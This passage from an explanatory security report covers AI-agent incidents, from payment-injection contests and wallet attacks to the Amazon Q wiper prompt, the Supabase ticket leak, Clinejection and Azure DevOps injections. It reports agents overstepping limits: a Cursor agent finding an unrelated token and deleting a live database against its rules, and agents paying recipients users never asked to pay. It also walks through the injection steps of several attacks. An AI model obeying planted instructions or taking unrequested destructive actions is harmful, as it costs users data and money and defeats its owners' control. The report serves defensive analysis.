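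The 140 failures without the check were similarly concentrated, all coming from 24 sessions. One session produced 67 of them, and two produced half. Counted by session, about 3% of attackers got at least one forbidden payment out of an unprotected model. The data suggest that no more than about 0.38% of similar attackers would do so with the check.

Even the 0.38% bound may be slightly optimistic. According to Uchibeke, the 1,151 sessions of the live event came from only 459 internet addresses, so some players probably took part in several sessions. The bound also applies only to attackers like these, not to a professional thief who studies the software for months.

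### The trick behind most of the failures

Players caused most of the 140 failures by including a fake tool result in their own messages, which made it look as though the bank had already verified the recipient. They did this in 103 attempts at Level 2, from eight sessions. These attempts led to 111 unpermitted transfers when the models received the whole series of messages, but only one when they received the last message alone. Seven of the 14 models made at least one of these transfers.

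The trick was to give the models false evidence that the rule about recipients had been met, much as Amit persuaded the fictional travel agent Varda that a customer had already paid. It did not involve asking the models to ignore the rule. The authorisation check was unaffected because it looked up the actual recipient on the list.

Five of the 14 models made no unpermitted transfers, but Uchibeke argues that a company could not simply choose one of these, partly because so few sessions produced the failures. Another reason is that players wrote their attacks against the contest's own tellers, which all ran on one family of models, and a replayed attack stays the same when a different model refuses it. No attack at these levels beat more than five of the models, so a determined attacker who could practise on one of the apparently safe models might well do better.

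### What the contest leaves untested

Every attack was a direct injection. The check never examines the conversation, so it would treat a request the same way if a stranger's email had caused it. But the study did not test this, and emails and web pages may lead agents to make different kinds of harmful payment.

The agent also had only one dangerous tool, for transferring money in a simulated bank, so the results provide no direct evidence about leaked data or deleted files. Listing in advance who may receive a payment is fairly easy, and much easier than listing which files a coding agent may delete.

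The policy was also correct in this contest, but if a company approves the wrong recipient or sets a limit too high, the check will enforce the mistake. Uchibeke acknowledges that the original version examined each call separately, so an attacker could split a large payment into several small ones that each pass. A later draft adds running totals to catch this.

The study also included no honest customers, so it can't show how often the check would refuse a legitimate payment. Any bank would want to know that before installing it.

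Uchibeke rightly keeps Level 5 out of the main result, because its instructions told the model to call the transfer tool and said that a guard would intercept the call. With no guard present, 5,362 of 22,320 evaluations ended in a payment, and 3,683 of those payments went to the bank's own addresses. The models were largely following their instructions. With the check in place, all 9,385 attempted transfers failed because the policy permitted none.

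Uchibeke designed, ran and analysed a test of a product made by Uchibeke's own company. The paper discloses this, and APort has released the results and the analysis code so others can recompute nearly all the figures. The paper also reports that a planned comparison with human reviewers never took place and that the check tested at Level 4 was stricter than the published version. An independent team could still usefully repeat the experiment with its own attacks and policies.

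### Wallet agents that read planted instructions

In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) tested indirect injection on agents that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model each attempted ten tasks on a private test network (20 episodes in total). In six of the tasks, the agent came across instructions planted in material such as an invoice or a documentation page.

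The models themselves stopped most of these attacks. Both ignored a fake invoice and a fake exchange. Opus also declined a fake giveaway and a request to hand over ownership of a vault. Haiku reported that it had tried to follow those two, but a safety filter in the software running the agent blocked the attempts.

Both models did propose a deposit into a fake bridge. A bridge is a service that moves cryptocurrency from one blockchain to another, and this one sent the money to the attacker. The deposit looked like a legitimate one. Ghosh's guard, a kind of authorisation check, refused it because a trial run showed money leaving the wallet and nothing of value coming back. An ordinary allowlist also refused it. The guard would refuse a genuine bridge for the same reason, so an owner who uses one would have to approve it in advance.

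Twenty episodes are too few to estimate how often such attacks succeed. Ghosh also told the agents truthfully that they were working in a research test, which may have made them more careful. The fake bridge is still a good example of an attack that a careful model can miss, because nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

The guard has a second stage that APort's check lacks. After the trial run, it attaches conditions to the real transaction, such as a minimum amount that the recipient must receive, and the wallet cancels the whole transaction if any condition fails. This protects the owner if something changes between the trial run and the payment. In 50 scripted tests, an attacker made such a change, for example by raising a token's fee. A trial run alone stopped none of these attacks, but when the wallet enforced the conditions, the attacker gained nothing from any of them.

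Repeated small losses were harder to stop. In nine other scripted tests, the agent made a series of trades that each lost too little to break the rules, which is the same problem as payment splitting in the contest. A running total limits such losses but doesn't prevent them. With a budget of $5,000 per session, the attacker still gained between $4,530 and $4,760.

### Private data in a payment's memo field

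The memo field of a bank transfer carried an injection to bunq's assistant, and it can also leak private data. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested this on the simulated bank in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. The NOMOS software, from the company Corners, turns a written policy into rules for an authorisation check.

In one of the benchmark's nine attacks, an injection leads the agent to send the attacker $0 with details of the user's scheduled payments in the memo. A spending limit can't stop this because the amount is zero. NOMOS blocked the transfer in all 24 runs in which the agent attempted it, because the user had not named the recipient and had no earlier transactions with them. But it did not check the memo, and Yu and colleagues point out that the same memo would pass if it went to a known recipient.

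No private data reached the attacker in these tests. The gap would matter if the attacker were someone the user already pays, such as a shop or a former landlord. Developers could close much of it by having software write the memo, for example by copying an invoice number from the company's records, though users could then no longer add a personal note.

The rule on recipients also let through some payments that the user had not requested. Attacks on an unprotected agent running Gemma 4, a small open model, succeeded in 46.5% of 288 runs, and the check reduced this to zero. But in eight of the protected runs, the agent responded to the injection by paying someone the user already knew. With a second model, Llama 3.3, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, with payments totalling $41,250. Four of those payments, totalling $40,000, were made during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

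The benchmark does not count these as successful attacks, because the money never reached the attacker. The user would still have lost it, at least until the recipient agreed to send it back. Yu and colleagues suggest a rule that ties each payment to a specific request from the user, but they have not tested it.

They also warn that a transaction history is only as trustworthy as the process that adds to it. If anyone who has sent the user money counts as known, a stranger can become known by sending a payment. It would be safer to count only people the user has chosen to pay, or to have the user confirm.

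Stricter rules can also stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks, an effect this study measured and the contest did not. NOMOS blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill itself, the same difficulty as with the plumber's invoice. Overall success on ordinary banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a simulated Slack workplace, it fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Office assistants often have to contact people or open links that they find while reading, and a rule against destinations the user did not name blocks that work along with the attacks.

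Turning a policy into correct rules was also difficult. When a language model converted an airline's written policy into rules, NOMOS repaired or rejected 37% of them as defective. In a similar test with a shop's policy, one draft rule required customers to log in before the agent could do anything, which blocked the tools needed to log them in.

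## Amazon Q Developer: a planted instruction to delete files and cloud resources

Restricting a coding agent is harder than limiting bank transfers to approved recipients, because the agent deletes things as part of its normal work and often has access to a developer's whole computer. In July 2025, an attacker tried to make one such agent, Amazon Q Developer, wipe its users' computers and cloud data. Amazon unknowingly included the attacker's instruction in an official release, but an error in the attacker's code kept it from working.

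Amazon Q Developer is made by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The affected version was an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 total installations. AWS's bulletins don't give the number of customers who received the attacker's code.

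### From a leaked token to an official release

AWS keeps the extension's code in a public repository on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Anyone can propose a change, but adding it to the repository requires write access. AWS tested proposed changes automatically with its own service, CodeBuild, which held a token (a kind of password) for the repository.

That token also allowed CodeBuild to write to the repository. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), bulletin AWS-2025-015, describes the token as "inappropriately scoped". In a companion bulletin, AWS (2025) explains that CodeBuild ran the code in strangers' proposals on a machine that held the token, so a malicious proposal could extract it. The attacker extracted the token this way and used its write access to change the repository.

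Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* puts the public GitHub records of the later steps in order. The last row comes from AWS's bulletin.

| Time in July 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 | The attacker adds the planted instruction to a file in the repository |
| 13 July, 20:30 | The attacker changes the packaging script so that public releases include that file |
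| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | Amazon's developers remove the change to the packaging script |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | The news site 404 Media reports the attack |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its bulletin |

Version 1.84.0 was the current release for about 31 and a half hours. AWS found the attack while investigating a report about CodeBuild from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It replaced the token, removed the attacker's code and withdrew version 1.84.0. It also made tokens harder to extract from CodeBuild and advised customers not to automatically build code changes proposed by strangers.

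The repair to CodeBuild was incomplete. In August 2025, the security company Wiz took over another important AWS repository through a related weakness, partly because the new protection did not cover one process (Wiz's *CodeBreach*). AWS blocked this route within 48 hours and extended the protection in September.

The person claiming responsibility gave a different account of the break-in, saying they had submitted a proposal in late June from "a random account" and received administrator credentials "on a silver platter", as Zenity Labs quotes from 404 Media. Zenity found no June activity in the repository by the account that made the July changes, but the person may have used another account. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury said that outsiders still had not seen the proposal that extracted the token, and that AWS appeared to be deleting traces of the attacker from GitHub (The Stack's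 *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*). Outsiders can check the July changes, but they have to rely on AWS and the attacker for how the credentials were obtained.

AWS was slow to tell its customers. Three people reviewed the removal of the attacker's code on 18 July, which Zenity found unusual for that repository, so Amazon probably knew by then that the problem was serious. It explained the problem in a public bulletin five days later, after press reports. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* dates the bulletin to 19 July, but AWS's page and SC Media date it to 23 July, US time. The hacker reportedly wanted to see whether Amazon would publicly admit the problem, and Kevin McLaughlin of The Information judged that AWS had failed that test.

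### An instruction that arrived as software

The attacker's text reached customers through the software supply chain, the people, code and services that a program passes through to reach its users. The attack was neither direct nor indirect injection in the usual sense, because the person using the agent did not type the text and Amazon Q did not come across it in a web page or project file during a task.

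The altered extension was meant to start the command-line version of Amazon Q automatically, with the attacker's text as the first prompt. As in SearchLeak, the model would have received that text as if the user had written it, so training the model to distrust text from tools would not have helped.

Matt Moore, of the software security company Chainguard, told The Stack that AI was only the "bait" and that the real problem was a leaked credential. His argument is reasonable, because someone who can change an extension can delete files with ordinary code. Bargury noted that this attacker could have installed a backdoor on every affected machine. Better control of that credential would have stopped any of these attacks, whether or not they used a language model.

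The case still belongs with other abuses of agents because the planned damage depended on an agent. The attacker wrote a general goal in English and relied on the agent to find each user's files and cloud resources and choose how to delete them. Once the agent had the instruction, the attack would have worked like an injection in an email. Limits on what the agent could delete would have been equally effective against both.

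### Whether the wiper ran

AWS says the malicious code was "unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error" and changed nothing in customers' systems. Wiz says the code did execute on users' machines but failed because of a typo, and The Stack reports that the faulty prompt could be seen running there. These accounts are compatible if the extension tried to start the agent but the error kept the agent from acting.

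Corey Quinn, an expert on AWS, doubted that Amazon could know nothing had happened, because the attacker's text included an instruction to record deletions in a file on the user's computer, which Amazon could not inspect. AWS based its claim on inspecting the code rather than on customers' records, which weakens his objection. If the error always prevented the agent from starting, there would be no deletions to record. None of these accounts names a customer who lost data.

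It is less clear whether the error was deliberate. The hacker told 404 Media that the wiper was "designed to be defective" as a warning, but anyone whose attack failed would have a reason to say that. Bargury, however, described a careful attacker who waited for a Sunday and disguised the changes as routine work, which makes a careless mistake somewhat less likely. Even if the hacker was telling the truth, Amazon's customers had not agreed to take part in a test. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* described the actual risk of wiping as low.

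### What has to line up

If the code had run, the damage would have depended on four conditions:

- **Shell access.** The agent has to be able to run commands on the computer. They run with the user's permissions, so the agent can delete whatever the user can.
- **Valid cloud credentials.** To destroy anything beyond the computer, the agent needs a working login. The attacker's targets included stored data, virtual computers and user accounts on AWS. Many Amazon Q users probably had credentials for these on their machines, since they were using Amazon's own coding tool.
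- **No confirmation step.** If the software asks before each dangerous command, the user can refuse.
- **No separate backup.** If a copy survives somewhere the agent can't delete it, the user loses time but not the data.

The attack needed all four conditions to delete cloud data, but only the first, third and fourth to delete local files. The model also had to follow the instruction, and the published accounts don't show whether Amazon Q's model would have done so. A request to erase everything is easier to recognise as malicious than a request to pay a plausible supplier.

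The attacker had tried to meet the third condition. According to Zenity's reconstruction, the altered extension was meant to start Amazon Q with every tool already approved and without asking the user anything. A confirmation step inside the agent's own software can stop a bad command from the model, but it offers little protection when an attacker has changed that software. For cloud data, the cloud service could require its own confirmation, which an extension on the user's computer could not turn off.

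### Commands that ran without asking

Amazon Q's confirmation step also had gaps that did not depend on altered software. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), bulletin AWS-2025-019 of 7 October, responds to demonstrations by the security blog Embrace The Red. The affected products were Amazon Q and Kiro, AWS's AI program for writing code.

One group of flaws involved simple commands for searching files and displaying text, which Amazon Q ran without asking, presumably because they seemed harmless. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* reports that an attacker could exploit this to run any command on the developer's machine if the developer had a chat open and had the agent read a malicious file. An attacker could have used this ordinary indirect injection to cause the same kind of deletion as the July attack without breaking into Amazon's repository.

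A second flaw meant that commands for checking network connections could leak information, including access keys, through web address lookups. The third was in Kiro, where injected instructions could change settings files to run the attacker's code.

AWS fixed all three by requiring a person to confirm the actions, in updates on 17 July, 29 July and 1 August 2025. The first happened to come out on the same day as the compromised extension. The fix for Kiro applies only in Supervised mode, so users of the more independent Autopilot mode don't get the new confirmation step. Autopilot is a reasonable choice for someone who wants the agent to work unattended, but they need some other limit on what it can destroy.

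AWS published the bulletin more than two months after the last of these updates. Embrace The Red had complained that Amazon patched the leak "quietly", without an advisory. Customers who delay updates had little reason to install them promptly until they knew about the flaws.

### PocketOS: a production database deleted in nine seconds

Two accidents in 2026 illustrate deletion by an agent better than the Amazon Q wiper, which never ran. Neither involved an injection or an attacker, so they show how quickly an agent can destroy data once it has chosen a harmful action, but not how easily a stranger could make it choose one.

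PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the accident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login failed. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for an access token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database. Railway's API carried out the request without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

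Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules both warned against destructive actions, but Crane points out that such rules are only advice to the model. Crane published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation fits the events, but a model asked to explain a mistake can give a plausible reason that isn't the real one.

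#### Which credential, and what came back

Crane and Railway agree that the agent used a Railway token and made a single request. According to Crane, that request also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them in the volume they backed up. Later accounts have changed some of these facts. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent used an AWS key and then searched for the backups to delete them too.

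Crane had created the token only to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. In Railway's account of the accident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens did exist but admits that the design made it easy to create one with access to the whole account.

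Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and a token limited to staging should have blocked this deletion. But none is described as limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, which is what Crane wanted. Railway does offer finer permissions for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

Accounts based only on Crane's first post also get the outcome wrong. At that point, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers were rebuilding their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026)). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.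 The lasting harm was therefore disruption and a weekend of emergency work.

Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but requests from programs took effect immediately. At least one other customer had been surprised by this after deleting a volume on 13 April. A Railway employee told that customer in a help forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that such deletions were permanent. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

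The delay works regardless of why an agent deletes something, so it would also help against injection. It would not help if nobody noticed the deletion within 48 hours. A customer who needs to erase data immediately now has to wait, which seems acceptable for a live business database.

### 48,000 files deleted through links to other folders

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the post, which is no longer online. Antipov (2026) notes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

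The project analysed historical data on stock options. The developer had asked the agent to make repairs on a copy of the files, called the mirror, and to leave the originals alone. The agent completed ten jobs without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild the mirror (Internetua's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026)).

An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the original project. The agent's script followed them and deleted what it found there.

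Antipov reports that the script counted 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The other 48,218 were the developer's working files. The script deleted roughly 540 files a second, which left little chance to notice the mistake and stop it in time. The agent reported the problem itself, but only after the script had finished.

The deletion also removed data from the folder where Git, which records a project's history, kept its data. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it had lost the contents needed to restore the files. The developer had no current copy on another server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable, although some Reddit users suggested trying recovery software.

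The agent had permission to delete the mirror, and Windows allowed the same script to delete the originals, so this accident did not require a cloud credential. A confirmation step might not have helped much, because a request to delete the old mirror would have looked correct to anyone who had forgotten about the junctions.

Claude Code's sandbox limits which files the agent's commands can reach, but Antipov notes that it does not work on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. Even with the sandbox, the originals would have been safe only if they were outside the folders the agent was allowed to change. Renaming the old mirror and building the new one beside it would have been a simpler precaution. This would have taken more disk space, but the developer could have checked the result before deleting anything.

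## Supabase and Cline: agents holding wider credentials than their task needed

PocketOS lost its database because a token created to manage web domains could also delete a storage volume. Credentials that broad are just as useful to an attacker who can get an agent to read their text. In 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated that a customer's support ticket could make a developer's agent copy secrets out of a database on Supabase, a popular hosting platform. In February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of the coding tool Cline. A researcher had warned Cline weeks earlier that text in a public bug report could lead to the theft of such tokens. The release caused real but mild harm, and injection probably played a part in it, though this is unproven.

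### A support ticket that reached a private table

Developers can connect a coding agent to Supabase through a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models tools. General Analysis used Cursor, the same coding agent as in the PocketOS accident, with an imaginary company's customer-support database. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes its description of the attack, which in outline went as follows:

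1. A customer submitted a support ticket containing an injection.
2. The developer asked the agent to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent queried the database, and the result included the customer's text.
4. The agent then read a private table of integration tokens, which are access keys for other services.
5. It added the contents of that table to the ticket as a new message, where the customer could read them.

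The leak needed no outside web request, so the limits on web addresses that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted would not have stopped it. The agent only had to write a row in the database, and the company's own support page, which shows customers the messages on their tickets, delivered the data. Someone watching the network would have seen a developer's tool accessing the database and a customer opening a ticket, both routine events.

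Willison notes that most attacks exploiting the lethal trifecta depend on a user having combined several MCP servers, one with access to private data and another that can send data out. Supabase's server supplied all three parts by itself, because the same database held the secrets, the attacker's text and a place the attacker could read.

### Row-level security and the administrator's key

The database had row-level security, which should have kept customers from accessing each other's data, let alone the company's tokens. Row-level security is a set of rules, stored in the database, that determine which rows of a table each user may read or change. Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks* explains that every ticket and conversation in the support system belonged to a customer's account, and the rules used that link to determine who could see what.

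Suppose a table holds 10,000 messages, 12 of them Maria's. When Maria opens the support page, the application may ask the database for every message, but the database tests its rule on each row and returns only the 12. For a table T, a query with condition q from a user u returns

{ r ∈ T : q(r) and p(r, u) }

where p is the security rule, which is true if u may see row r. A programmer who forgets to write q properly does no harm, because p still applies.

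Some software needs access to all the data, such as a program that bills all customers at the end of the month. Supabase therefore has a role called service_role, for which p is in effect always true. Cursor's agent was using this role, so its query for the tokens returned the whole table. The rule could not account for the fact that a customer's text had prompted the query, because the database could identify only the role making it.

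Supabase objects to the word "bypass". In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), it says that row-level security stays fully enforced when an agent connects, but acknowledges that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this demonstration. The objection is fair as a point about the software, because any program with the same key would have seen the same rows, and MCP added no new vulnerability to the database. But the enforced rules would not have protected a company's tokens, because they placed no limit on this role.

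If the agent had connected with a database role that could read only the tickets table, its query for the tokens would have failed, even if it had still followed the injection. But developers also use these agents to build and alter databases, and few will want to create a new role each time the task changes.

### What Supabase changed

Supabase first tried to make the model less likely to obey injected instructions. In July 2025, one of its engineers wrote on Hacker News that the company had started wrapping query results in a warning not to follow instructions inside them. When Supabase tested the warning on weaker models, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 3.5, the published attacks stopped working. The engineer called this a mitigation, not a solution, and complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages.

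Other programmers in the discussion were unimpressed. One compared the approach to cleaning up a stranger's code and then running it with full trust, which the commenter thought had never worked. By September, Supabase largely agreed, acknowledging that its warnings and its experiments with a classifier had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

The more dependable change was read-only mode, which Supabase's current instructions recommend. It runs the agent's queries as a database user that cannot write and disables the other tools that make changes. The table shows how this mode affects what an injection might make the agent do.

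| Action by a steered agent | In read-only mode |
|---|---|
| Copy private data into a support ticket | Blocked |
| Change or delete records | Blocked |
| Pause a project or deploy new code | Blocked |
| Read a private table | Still possible |
| Give the developer a false or incomplete answer | Still possible |
| Send out what it has read through some other tool, such as a web fetch | Still possible |

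Read-only mode would have stopped this demonstration, because the data could leave only by being written to the ticket. It also protects against the kind of deletion that PocketOS suffered. But it doesn't limit how much the agent can read, and many coding agents also have a web tool or a command line that they could use to send that data out. Supabase considers injection the main danger even with writing turned off. The setting is also optional, so a developer who connects an agent in a hurry may never turn it on.

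Supabase's other two restrictions would not have helped much. One limits the agent to a single project, but the tickets and the tokens were in the same database. The other turns off groups of tools, but this attack needed only the ability to run database queries, which is the main reason to connect an agent. Restricting access to particular tables would have helped more. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* suggests putting a gateway between the model and the database that blocks any query on the tokens table unless the agent's policy allows it. Pomerium sells access-control software, but the suggestion is sound, and a restricted database role could block the same queries for free.

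Cursor and similar programs normally ask the user to approve each tool call. An attentive developer who had asked for a list of tickets would have good reason to refuse a query on a table of access keys, so approval is more useful here than for a plausible bank transfer. But Supabase warns that people tire of approving requests, and that part of a request may be off-screen.

Supabase's firmest advice is never to connect an agent to a live database, and to use a development copy or anonymised data instead. In the post giving this advice, Supabase acknowledges that many of its customers build directly on the live database, alone and with no security team. To follow the advice, they would first have to set up a second environment. The company reported no case of a customer losing data through such a connection.

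Supabase recommends CaMeL for anyone who runs both the model and the database. In this design, one model reads untrusted text but has no tools, while another controls the tools and never sees the text. A commenter on Hacker News had proposed something similar, with ordinary code between the two models to enforce the rules. In the support example, the model with database access would plan the query for recent tickets before the other model read them, and nothing in a ticket could add a second query. The agent would be less flexible. For instance, if a customer mentioned an order number, the agent could look it up only if the developer had provided a way to do so.

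### Cline: an agent that sorted bug reports

A developer was sitting in front of the agent in the Supabase demonstration, but the agent in the Cline case ran unattended. Cline is an open-source coding agent whose developers keep its code on GitHub, where anyone can open an "issue" to report a bug. On 21 December 2025 they added a workflow, an automated job on GitHub's machines, in which Anthropic's Claude read and replied to each new issue.

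Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue, and the job inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. Claude could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes the combination as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

The job's credentials looked modest. It could read the code, which was already public, and reply to issues, but it could not change the code. The only secret it could reach directly was the key for its paid access to Claude. Someone reviewing those permissions could reasonably have concluded that the worst outcome was rude comments on issues and a large bill for using Claude.

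The list left out the build cache, a shared store where automated builds save downloaded components so that later builds start faster. On GitHub, any job in a project can use this cache, even one that was never set up to. Cline's nightly job, which published test versions of the product, reused files from it. Commands running in the triage job could therefore tamper with files that the nightly job would later reuse, and that job had the tokens for publishing Cline.

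Those tokens also gave wider access than their names suggested. Two of the marketplaces that distribute Cline tie a token to the publisher rather than to one product. On npm, a public registry of software packages, the test and finished versions of Cline's command-line program shared one package. So a token meant for nightly tests could release an update to every user.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found this chain in late December and described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). Khan tested the first step on a copy of the project, using a private key, and Claude ran the planted command every time. The test showed that text in an issue could take control of the triage job, but it did not go on to steal Cline's tokens.

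### Thirty-nine days, and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, wrote again on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and sent a last email on 7 February, but received no useful reply. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within half an hour.

Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. Its staff then checked a management page, which listed no active tokens because it did not display the exposed one. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working credentials for Cline. Khan passed the message on, and the next day Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

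At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that the user had not asked for, but the program was otherwise identical to the previous release. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) gives the same starting time and the same description of the change. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later, and revoked the right token.

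#### How many machines

Cline has published no count of affected users. The security company StepSecurity put downloads at roughly 4,000, and Microsoft noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Downloads can outnumber installations because automated systems also fetch packages and one person may fetch the same package twice. The number of affected machines is unknown, but it was far below the "millions of developers" in Khan's warning. That figure referred to Cline's editor extensions, whose tokens the company had successfully replaced.

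Cline found no sign that anyone took user data, and maintains that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk". The second claim understates the risk. OpenClaw is a legitimate project, but PromptArmor found its default settings open to leaks, and people who had not chosen to install it were unlikely to have secured it. The attacker could have done far more harm with the same token, because an installation script can run any command the user can.

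#### From injection to stolen token

Several accounts state as fact that the attacker used the triage agent. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw". An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, also concludes that the attacker came across Khan's publicly visible test and used it before Khan had announced anything.

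The people closest to the case are more cautious about how the token was stolen. Cline confirms that the flaw existed and that an outsider used one of its exposed tokens, but its post-mortem does not explain how the outsider got it. Khan found strange failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, consistent with cache tampering, but called it "unclear" whether the tampering began with the triage agent, though that was the most obvious route. After the release, Khan wrote that the culprit was "presumably" whoever had exploited the flaw. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method of theft.

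Injection is still by far the most likely explanation. The route was open at the right time, the failures fit it, and an attacker could have reached the stolen token through it. But there is no record of the issue that started the attack, or of Claude running the attacker's commands. Another vulnerable job in the same project could have given access to the same cache, and tokens sometimes leak in more ordinary ways.

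### What Cline changed

Cline removed the triage agent and said any replacement would be able to read but not run commands. Jobs that hold publishing credentials no longer use the shared cache, so their builds take longer. Cline also stopped using permanent npm tokens. Each release now gets its authority from the build job that produces it, along with a signed record of its source code.

That last change would have mattered most on 17 February, when the attacker published eight days after Cline had fixed the original vulnerability. This was possible only because the old token never expired. With temporary credentials, an attacker who controls the release job while it runs might still publish something, but would have to do it then and could not keep a token for later.

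Khan had also advised publishing nightly versions under a separate name, with credentials that work for nothing else. Cline's list of repairs does not include this. It would be useful because anyone who stole the nightly credentials could then reach only the people who test nightly versions.

The company now also tests whether old credentials have stopped working, instead of relying on a management page, and has promised a formal process for handling reports. A working security inbox in January would probably have prevented the incident.

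### The same pattern later in 2026

In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan described similar attacks on coding agents from three other companies, Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Comments and titles on GitHub led the agents to reveal keys and tokens from automated builds (VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*). The agent could post these secrets as a comment on the same page. As in the Supabase leak, the attacker could then read the stolen data in a place where the agent was supposed to write.

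On 21 July, Manifold Security published a demonstration of an attack on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. The injection was in the description of a pull request (a proposed code change). The text was invisible in a browser but readable by the agent, as *Invisible Ink* (2026) explains, so a developer who checked the request first would have noticed nothing wrong. When the developer's agent reviewed the request, it could then leak data from other projects.

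Microsoft had already built a defence against injected text into some of the tools that connect agents to Azure DevOps, but not into the one that returns pull request descriptions. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that such injections can make an agent access sensitive data with the developer's permissions. The agent becomes another confused deputy, using those permissions for whoever wrote the description. Extending the defence to descriptions would close this gap. Limiting the agent's login to the project under review would protect more, because it would work even if the model followed the injected text. However, the agent could not then look up shared code in another project, which reviewers sometimes need to do.

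The pattern was still present a year after the Supabase demonstration, in a product from a company with far more security staff than Supabase or Cline.

### Whose authority, and whose text

The three cases look alike once it is clear whose authority each agent was using and who could write to what it read.

| Case | Who could write what the agent read | Whose authority the agent used | What that authority reached beyond the task |
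|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase (demonstration) | Any customer who could submit a ticket | A database administrator's | Every table, including the access tokens |
| Cline (flaw demonstrated; release a loss) | Anyone with a GitHub account | The project's automated build system's | The shared cache, and through it the publishing tokens |
| Azure DevOps (demonstration) | Anyone who could propose a change to the project | The reviewing developer's | The developer's other projects |

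In each row, the writer had less authority than the agent, but the size of the gap varied. It was widest for Cline, because a new GitHub account is free and the tokens could be used to change software on other people's computers. The gap may be quite small in Azure DevOps, because the person proposing a change in a private company is often a colleague, or a contractor with access to some projects but not others.

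The excess access was also easier to find in the Supabase case than in Cline's. Anyone who checked which key the Supabase agent was using would have seen the problem. Cline's developers could have read every permission they had given the triage job and still missed it, because the danger came from a store that the job shared with another. They would have had to check which other jobs used anything the triage job could change. The CodeBuild token that exposed Amazon Q was a related problem.

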